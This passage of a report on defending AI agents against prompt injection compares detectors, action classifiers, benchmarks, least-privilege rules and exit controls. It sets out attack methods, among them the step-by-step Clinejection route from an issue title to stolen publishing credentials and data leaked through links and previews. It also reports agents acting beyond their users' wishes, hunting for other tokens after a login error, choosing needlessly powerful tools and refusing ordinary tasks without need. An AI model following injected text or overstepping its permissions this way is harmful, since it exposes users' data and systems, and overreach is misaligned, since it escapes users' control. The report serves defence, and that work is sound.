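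The SecPO results come from models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they may not apply to agents that reason step by step. Chen and colleagues have released the trained models, and a compressed version of the larger one runs on a single graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Firms that host their own models can use these. Most firms rent a model instead, so their main decision about training is which model to rent.

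OpenAI trains against adaptive attacks on a much larger scale. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, trained against several defending models at once. Wallace and colleagues rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and still completing their original tasks. Without the task requirement, a defender could do well by refusing to do anything. The training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

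### Scanning incoming text

A detector examines an email, web page or other tool result before the agent reads it and estimates whether it contains an injection. The system can then delete the suspicious passage, withhold the whole document or pass it on with a warning. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code adds a warning that the agent should distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm then does little harm because the agent can still read the document, but the model that the attacker is trying to mislead still decides whether to follow the injection.

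Detectors have the most trouble with text that looks like normal business correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies, and that input filters usually miss them. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack to OpenAI that looked like a routine work email and succeeded in half of their tests.

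OpenAI explains that a filter for such attacks has to detect lies, often without the context it needs. Suppose an email asks for Dana's current contract prices before a meeting on Thursday. Whether this is an attack depends on who sent it and whether there is a meeting. The email's text doesn't settle either question, so a better text classifier would not help much.

### Checking actions before they run

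An action classifier checks whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do. In Dana's case, this is easier than the detector's task. She asked for a summary of her unread mail, but the assistant is trying to forward contract prices to an outside address. The classifier can recognise that mismatch without seeing the email.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional setting. It combines an action classifier with the detector described above. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results because they might contain an injection, and removes the agent's explanations because a hijacked agent might argue persuasively for a bad action.

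The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same evidence before deciding. Among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% after the first stage to 5.7% after both. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it rose from 6.6% to 17%. No attacker was involved in those 52 cases, so the 17% is not a miss rate for injections. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier usually identified the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly classified them as approved by the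 user.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. Together, these rules make an occasional wrong block tolerable and limit how long a hijacked agent can keep trying.

The classifier doesn't check some actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project folder, which are always allowed. Anthropic relies on version control to let people review those edits, so a firm that doesn't review them has less protection than the classifier's figures suggest.

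People may not be a better check, since users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers in a study caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%, and that Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans after the study.

Anthropic argues that an attack must get past the detector and the classifier independently. The argument is fairly good, because the detector examines incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions. Still, an injection that leads the agent through a series of reasonable-looking actions might get past both. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that, in small samples, untrusted code ran in three or four of every five trials with auto mode on. The July test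 in which all 720 attempts failed did not include his attack.

### The Gray Swan competition and benchmark

The largest public comparison of models comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

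The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Participants controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply, so a harmful attack that left a visible trace counted as a failure. But participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, but the share of attempts that caused harm could have been higher because of the concealment rule.

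Gray Swan later built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, choosing attacks that tended to work on several models. Anthropic ran the attacks against its own models and those of other developers. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
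| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

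Anthropic helped develop the benchmark, so its comparison with competitors deserves some caution. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other developers' public services may have included some. A model can also have a low attack success rate partly because it is cautious. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks on another benchmark, AgentDyn, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They found that unnecessary refusals accounted for much of Opus 5's low score.

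Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved in version 5.1.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%. The measured figure was 20.0%, so the attempts were not independent.

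The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 14% chance of hijacking the model in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is then 3.1%, and the chance of success within 15 attempts is about 20%, which matches both measurements. Other patterns would also fit, but this one shows how much risk can differ between two firms that use the same model. A firm in the vulnerable group has about a 90% chance of at least one hijack within 15 attempts, while a firm in the other group has no chance of one.

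In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of the successes were in the same scenario. If every attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

This doesn't affect the expected yearly loss for an average firm, since the expected number of hijacks is still attempts times the success rate. But the hijacks are concentrated in a few deployments. Someone who attacks one firm repeatedly will either keep failing or succeed fairly soon.

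### Results by surface

Anthropic also tested its models on coding, computer use and browsing, which it calls surfaces. The table shows success rates per attempt with reasoning turned on, and then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
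| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40), detector |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14), detector |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129), auto mode |

The tests differ too much for their results to rank the surfaces by risk. In the coding test, an automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised its attacks against the test cases. The browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training.

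In coding, switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the injection success rate by a factor of about 12, and adding the detector to Opus 5 cut it by a further factor of about 3. A firm that rents its model may be able to upgrade for little more than the cost of retesting its agent, so it should probably do that before buying a separate detector.

The detector reduced successful injection attempts in coding by about 70% for Opus 4.8 and 68% for Opus 5, so better training had not made it redundant. But the reduction was only 9% for Mythos 5, so a firm cannot assume that a detector will be equally effective with every model.

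A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it resists prompt injection. With no safeguards in place, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in 29.7% of browser attempts and the less capable Sonnet 5 in 0.93%. But Mythos 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a firm should look for results on the surface its agent will use.

With auto mode on, no browser attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but it is statistically compatible with attempts succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic's browser products always run the detector, but a deployer who uses the model through its own software may have neither auto mode nor the detector unless it builds them.

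### Attackers who adapt

Low attack success rates on fixed attacks have been misleading before. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

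Their result is a good reason to give little weight to tests whose attacks were fixed before the defence existed. The Gray Swan benchmark partly has this weakness, because it replays stored attacks instead of revising them for each model. But their result doesn't mean that every defence will fail nine times out of ten. SecPO held the same kind of attack to an 8.8% success rate on AgentDojo, even with 800 attempts per task.

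OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human participants. GPT-Red could query the model repeatedly and had not trained on those scenarios. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an item's price to $0.50, ordering a new expensive item and offering it at that price, and cancelling another customer's order.

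OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so criminals don't have this tool. But the vending-machine test suggests that an attacker can do well without full knowledge of the target if it can practise on a close copy. Many firms build agents on the same few products, and an attacker can subscribe to one and practise on it.

### From a benchmark rate to one deployment

Published failure rates for the GPT-5.6 family vary enormously with the test.

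| Test | Failure rate | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan competition, replayed | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| New GPT-Red attacks on the 2025 competition's scenarios | Below 4% per attempt | Wallace and colleagues |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% | Anthropic |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 20.0% | Anthropic |
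| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and task sets excluded from training | From 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |

The 0.05% figure covers attacks typed into the conversation, so it has little bearing on hidden text in an email. The last row comes from a deliberately hard test, and some of its failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases. Which number to use as the model's hijack rate depends on the attacks the agent will face. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* makes a similar point about Opus 4.8, whose rates differ by an order of magnitude between surfaces.

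The choice of model matters for a security budget. The earlier calculation for Dana's firm used an invented hijack rate of 5% and gave an expected loss of $100,000 a year. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss is $62,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% and $4,000 at Opus 5's rate of 0.2%. A $10,000 detector that halves the hijack rate is easily worth buying for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it would save $31,000 a year, but it would save only $2,000 a year for Opus 5.

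Neither estimate is reliable enough to base the purchase decision on. The benchmark's attacks had already worked on several models, so they are probably stronger than most injections in ordinary email, and the real loss from mass attacks may be lower than estimated. But an attacker who specifically wanted Dana's prices could practise on the same assistant and might succeed far more often than 0.2% of the time. If the true rate for Opus 5 in her firm's setup were 2%, the loss would be $40,000 and the detector would again be worth buying.

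A benchmark is more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often attacks will succeed against a particular firm. If two models face the same attacks on a surface like the firm's own, a tenfold difference in attack success rates probably means that one model is more resistant, even if neither rate matches what the firm would see. A difference such as 2.0% against 2.6% is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

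To estimate its own rate, the firm has to test the complete agent, with the tools, instructions and guardrails it will use. This has become affordable. Chen and colleagues have published a testing system that makes up to 800 adaptive attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tasks for less than $200 in total. Adapting it to Dana's mailbox would take some engineering time, and the firm should run it on a copy with invented data. It should record which tasks the attacker hijacked as well as the average rate, because a persistent attacker would probably succeed on those tasks again.

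## Limiting what an agent may do

A hijacked agent can use only the permissions it has. In the first calculation for Dana's firm, the agent could reach valuable data in half of all hijacks, and the expected loss was $100,000 a year. If narrower access cut that share to 5%, the expected loss would fall to $10,000. It would still fall tenfold if the firm had badly underestimated how often attackers succeed.

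### How agents come to hold too much

Most excess permissions are first granted for convenience. In its guidance on least privilege for agents, Microsoft (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to look things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so someone grants write access, usually more than the fixes require, and nobody revisits the decision. Other teams give a pilot project administrator rights to get it running and never remove them. Temporary access with no expiry date also becomes permanent.

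An agent that uses a person's account can do everything that person can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. The assistant needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. The paper cites an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer type of token, restricted to reading the one repository, would have prevented that.

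Default settings add to the problem. Microsoft warns in its documentation that its identity service allows every token request from an agent unless customers set a policy that blocks unapproved ones. Users also widen access themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules look narrow but amount to full shell access, because they cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

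It is hard to say exactly how common excess permissions are. The Cloud Security Alliance figure that Choi cites, 74% of organisations, comes from a survey, and organisations may not know what their agents can reach. Direct measurements exist mainly for older kinds of automation. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 academic study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. The Microsoft figure may overstate the excess, because the company sells permission-management software and some unused permissions exist for emergencies. The GitHub result is more relevant to agents, because many coding agents now run inside such workflows.

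### From an issue title to publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an agent to sort new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The agent could read and edit files, search the web and run shell commands. Writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explained how a stranger could use it to take over Cline's releases:

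1. The attacker posts an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Cline's workflow puts the title straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs the package with a shell command, and the package's installation script runs the attacker's code.
3. The code fills the project's cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the older entries to make room, and the code puts doctored files in their place.
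4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly version loads the doctored files, which send its publishing credentials to the attacker.

The credentials for the nightly version could also publish the version that most people use.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition, at 0.5% per attempt. But in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the agent installed the package every time. Coding agents routinely install missing packages, so the instruction probably didn't look much like an attack.

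The agent did not need shell access to sort issues, which requires reading files and running a few GitHub commands. Khan recommended removing the shell along with the ability to write and edit files. With those permissions removed, an attacker could still have made the agent mislabel an issue, but not run code.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, got no answer, and published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers removed the agent within 30 minutes, but while replacing their credentials they deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts downloads at about 4,000.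 OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was small. Khan couldn't confirm that the thief had gained access through the issue-sorting agent, but considered it the most obvious explanation.

### Listing what an agent can reach

Cline's agent had GitHub permissions to read the code and write to issues, but not to change the code. A review of those permissions alone would have missed the cache that connected the agent to the publishing job.

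Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause a system to do, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. A firm listing an agent's effective authority should start from the credentials rather than the list of tools, because a tool called "list issues" may use a token that can also delete the repository. For each tool, the firm can record which account or token the tool uses and everything that account or token allows.

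The next step is to look for places where the agent can leave data that a process with more permissions will later use. Cline's cache was one such place, and shared folders, ticket queues and configuration files can be others.

The list should also include any credentials stored in files or settings the agent can open, because any token it can find is in practice one of its permissions. Anthropic describes an agent that got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, with no attacker involved.

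Dana's assistant has tools only for reading, searching, deleting and sending mail, but its effective authority includes any account she can recover by email. Her mailbox receives password-reset codes, so an attacker could request a reset for her account in the firm's customer database and have the hijacked assistant forward the code.

Microsoft recommends reviewing each agent's combined permissions, because access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk when each system is reviewed separately. A firm that does this should also test whether the resulting list is accurate. Cline's developers had checked their tokens on a management page that showed none active, but the stolen token still worked. They now test whether revoked credentials fail.

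### Narrowing by task, resource, argument and time

Once the list exists, the firm can cut it in several ways. The table applies four of them to Dana's assistant.

| Narrow by | Example rule | What a hijacked assistant could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | No sending or deleting during the morning summary | Write a false summary |
| Resource | Only today's unread messages | Read about thirty emails |
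| Argument | Replies go only to people already in the conversation | Send data to an attacker who started the conversation |
| Time | Archive search works for ten minutes after Dana asks for it | Search the archive during those ten minutes |

The argument rule still allows the agent to reply to an attacker who starts a conversation by sending an email. Allowing replies only to existing customers would be safer.

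To make such rules possible, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner, instead of a shared password or a borrowed account. The identity stays the same, but extra permissions expire when the task ends. Each system the agent contacts should check the permissions again rather than assume that an earlier component has done so.

Parkinson and colleagues propose lending an agent more powerful permissions for shorter periods. In their illustrative scheme, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, and the longest loan is 60 minutes divided by the weight. An agent could therefore hold read access for up to an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for just under seven. They have not yet built the system, and the weights are arbitrary, but it is sensible to give an agent its most dangerous permissions for the shortest time.

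When a read permission expires, any data already read stays in the session's context. If the assistant has copied six years of prices from the archive, it still has them after losing access. Under Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, a session that has held both private data and untrusted text can't gain an outside channel until the system has discarded its context, even if the read permission expired long ago.

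### Why the model can't be relied on to limit itself

An agent may choose a broad tool even when a narrow one would do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated scenarios with no attacker. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the 11 models tested used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios.

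Errors made the use of powerful tools much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 more scenarios, and after trying two in another 35. An agent with broad permissions may therefore leave them unused in a demonstration but use them when a service returns errors.

Telling a model each tool's privilege level helps only partly. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models with that information added to the tool descriptions. Needless use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until all the narrow ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary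 worked best, raising the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Models are even less restrained under attack. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four models to 122 working tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files. They inserted harmful requests with plausible justifications into ordinary tasks, making 500 attacks on each model in each of two agent designs. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.05% of the time when it wrote a complete plan first. Planning first lowered the success rate for three of the models but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-v3.

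The models were somewhat less likely to destroy data or infrastructure than to tamper with a user's workspace, especially when they had planned ahead, but at least 65% of attacks succeeded in every category. Zhang and colleagues used no extra defences, and newer models resist injection much better, so these results are a poor guide to how often current models are hijacked. The experiment suggests that a model hijacked by an injection will usually use a dangerous permission if it has one. It doesn't show how much harm least privilege would have prevented, because it didn't compare broad permissions with narrow ones.

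### Rules that software enforces on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces least privilege outside the model. A program between the agent and its tools checks every call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. The program blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

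Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them based on the user's task and updates them as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week".

| What the agent has just learned | Calls the rules now allow | Type of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | Searching for that one email | Initial rules |
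| The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Also reading recent mail, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Expansion, which needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | The same, but Slack messages can go only to "alice" | Narrowing, which is automatic |
| An injected email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger | No change | Expansion refused, or never proposed |

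An injection could manipulate the model that updates the rules, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions about sets of constraints, to check whether each proposed update would allow anything the old rules didn't. Updates that allow nothing new take effect automatically. Any other update needs approval, either from a person or from a fixed setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

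On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

Much depends on that 6%, because an approver has to tell legitimate expansions from malicious ones, and in the example both came from the text of an email. An approver who accepts every expansion gives the attacker the same permissions as Alice. The initial rules can also be too broad, which the solver cannot detect because it only compares later rules with earlier ones. Even good rules leave the agent some freedom. The Slack rule fixes the recipient but not the content, so an injection could still put false information in the summary.

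### Judging permissions by the harm they allow

A rule limiting an agent is useful only if it covers the harmful actions. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks by reading tickets, alerts and logs. The injected text was designed to make them change a network's configuration without approval or reveal a map of its internal structure. Three small models faced 80 attack scenarios each, or 240 in total. With no defence, they took 198 unsafe actions, including 186 configuration changes and 12 reads of the network map.

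One defence was a fixed list of allowed tools that left out the configuration tool. It stopped all 186 unsafe configuration changes but none of the 12 unsafe reads. The overall rate of unsafe actions fell from 82.5% to 5%, but a firm mainly worried about leaks would have gained nothing. The list also blocked all 30 configuration changes that had proper approval, so it removed a legitimate part of the agent's job.

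Shayoni and colleagues then tried a rule that checked the device, the exact change, the maintenance window and the approval status against records that the attacker couldn't edit. The defence, which also restricted reads of the network map, stopped all 240 attacks and let all 30 approved changes through. The perfect score was almost inevitable, because none of the attacks came with a valid approval record. The test was more useful for showing that the agent could keep a dangerous tool for approved work. An attacker who could alter the approval records would defeat the rule.

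*NetInjectBench* shows why permissions should depend on the harm an action can do rather than on the tool's name. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, rate tools by whether their effects can be reversed, are visible to outsiders or transfer value. Reading is low risk, reversible changes are medium risk, and sending, deleting, sharing or paying is high risk. Their system hides medium- and high-risk tools from the agent until the task needs them and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation.

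That test works well for actions that change something, but reading the network map would probably count as low risk under it. So would searching Dana's archive, which changes nothing but exposes the firm's most valuable data. A firm should therefore judge what an action can change separately from what it can reveal.

| Action by Dana's assistant | Can anyone undo it? | Could it expose sensitive data? | Sensible rule |
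| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a newsletter to a folder | Yes | No | Allow |
| Permanently delete a folder | No | No | Ask Dana |
| Search the archive for prices | Nothing to undo | Yes | Allow only when Dana asks for it |
| Email a colleague | No | Somewhat | Allow |
| Email a new outside address | No | Yes | Ask Dana, and refuse if the session has read both prices and strangers' mail |

The last rule breaks up the lethal trifecta, so it depends on what the assistant did earlier. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) enforces such rules by recording the actions in each session and refusing prohibited combinations. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if every hijack had succeeded. Data theft on AgentDojo fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of work.

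Harm that takes only one action is harder to stop this way, because there is no combination of actions to prohibit. For those attacks, Muruaga's system compares each action with a description of the task fixed at the start of the session. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulate it. Attacks that use an action the task needs will probably still work, though checking the details of each call, as Progent does, would help with some of them.

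### Approval as a permission for one action

When an agent asks before acting, the person who clicks "approve" grants it permission for that one action. This is in principle the narrowest permission possible, but how well it limits the agent depends on how carefully the person checks each request.

Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code requests, up from 93%. The high rate is little evidence by itself that users review carelessly, because most requests are harmless. If 3% of requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

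The study of paid testers is better evidence. They caught only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing people with its own auto mode. But neither point easily explains the decline within a session.

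At these rates, approval is a weak control. If Dana caught 13.6% of bad actions, her approvals would save $13,600 of the $100,000 expected loss, whereas halving the loss would save $50,000. If she caught 5%, they would save $5,000. She would also have to answer all the assistant's other approval requests.

Some requests are hard to judge even for an attentive person. In Khan's attack on Cline, the package address began with the name of Cline's own repository, although the code could come from an attacker's copy. A developer who read the command carefully might well have approved it. But a person needs no technical knowledge to judge a message such as "Send 412 emails about contract prices to an address you have never written to".

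People also seem to pay more attention to requests about things they understand. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically.

Approval is therefore most useful for actions that are rare, irreversible and easy to understand, such as payments to new recipients, permanent deletions and new grants of access. Microsoft recommends extra approval for deletions, exports and changes of privilege, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review important changes to live systems.

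Parkinson and colleagues argue that the software should write the permission request from information it already has, such as the task and the data involved, because an injection can control the agent's own explanation. They would also combine related requests. In their simulated attack, an agent meant to summarise public issues starts requesting access to private repositories, one per minute. The owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts.

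### When narrow permissions get in the way

The main objection to these limits is that a tightly restricted agent does less. The fixed list in *NetInjectBench* is an extreme case, since it blocked every approved change. Muruaga's more flexible rules still lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Some legitimate work also looks exactly like an attack. For example, a developer moving private code into a public repository needs the same combination of permissions as a thief.

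Yang and colleagues' scenarios offer a partial answer, because the narrow tools could do the whole job in each one. Many broad permissions save setup time but add nothing to what the agent can achieve on its usual tasks. Cline's issue-sorting agent would have lost very little without shell access.

A restricted agent may also make mistakes because it lacks information. If Dana's assistant can read only today's unread mail, it may describe a customer's complaint as new when she settled it last week. It may also report an old price as current because it can't read the email that changed it. The summary would look complete, so Dana might act on it. The firm could let the assistant read the earlier messages in each conversation without opening the rest of the archive. It could also make the assistant list what it couldn't check. The first change adds some exposure, but much less than full access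 to the archive would, and the second adds some clutter to the summary.

People may also turn off restrictions that interrupt them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A strict policy may therefore leave agents with more access than a moderate policy that people can tolerate.

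A firm can find a workable set of permissions by starting with narrow ones and logging each refusal. If the assistant needs the same extra permission in most of its tasks, its owner can consider making it permanent. Parkinson and colleagues suggest this kind of review, along with removing permissions that go unused for a set period. Frequent use shows that a permission is needed, but not that it's safe to hold all the time. Even if Dana needs the archive every afternoon, the assistant could still lose access to it every morning while it reads strangers' mail.

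## Blocking and detecting data on its way out

Even with tighter permissions, a hijacked mail assistant might read thirty of Dana's emails, a few of which could contain prices. The emails are worth nothing to the attacker until they leave the firm. In the first calculation for Dana's firm, data got out in 40% of the hijacks that reached something valuable. Exit controls that cut this share to 4% would lower the expected loss from $100,000 a year to $10,000, without anyone having to recognise the injection.

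### Routes out of an agent

Data can leave by obvious routes, such as email, or as a side effect of actions that look harmless. To load a page or an image, software sends the full web address to the server that hosts it, and servers commonly log those addresses. If a hijacked agent adds a customer's price to the end of an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the price in the log even if no such page exists.

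| Route | Control | What ordinary users lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email and chat messages | List of allowed recipients, with approval for new ones | Quick replies to new contacts |
| Web requests | Check on the exact address, or a list of allowed sites | Pages with personal or newly created addresses |
| Images and link previews that load automatically | No loading from addresses the model wrote | Pictures and previews in answers |
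| Links for the user to click | Remove them, or show the full address first | One-click access to sources |
| Code that opens network connections | Sandbox without network access | Live data and new software packages |
| Writes to shared documents, tickets and forms | Write only where every reader may see the data | Updates to tickets that customers can read |
| The answer itself | Limit the agent to data its reader may see | Answers that draw on internal records |

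The last route matters little for Dana because she is the one reading the answer, but in a public support chat the reader may be the attacker.

A link sends data out only if the user clicks it, which gives them a chance to notice something, but this is weak protection. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024, that let an attacker hide inbox data as invisible characters in a link the user was asked to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

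In chat apps, a link can leak data even if nobody clicks it, because many of these apps fetch a preview as soon as a message contains a link. PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products, found that the agent OpenClaw leaks data this way by default when people use it through Telegram. Apps that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages (Willison, 2024), which inconveniences users very little.

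### Source-sink analysis

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to find where ChatGPT needs controls. An attack needs both a source, which is any way for an outsider to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party.

Suppose Dana's assistant has three sources (email, web pages and shared documents) and four sinks (sending mail, loading web addresses, displaying images and deleting messages), which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, the firm can check whether both can occur in the same session and which control would stop an attack that used them. A mail filter affects the four combinations that start with email. A block on images affects three, one for each source, so it still works when an injection arrives through an unfiltered channel.

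Deleting messages is a sink that sends no data out, so closing every route in the table would not prevent it. Nor would it prevent fraud or sabotage. These sinks need their own limits. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds.

### EchoLeak and its failed barriers

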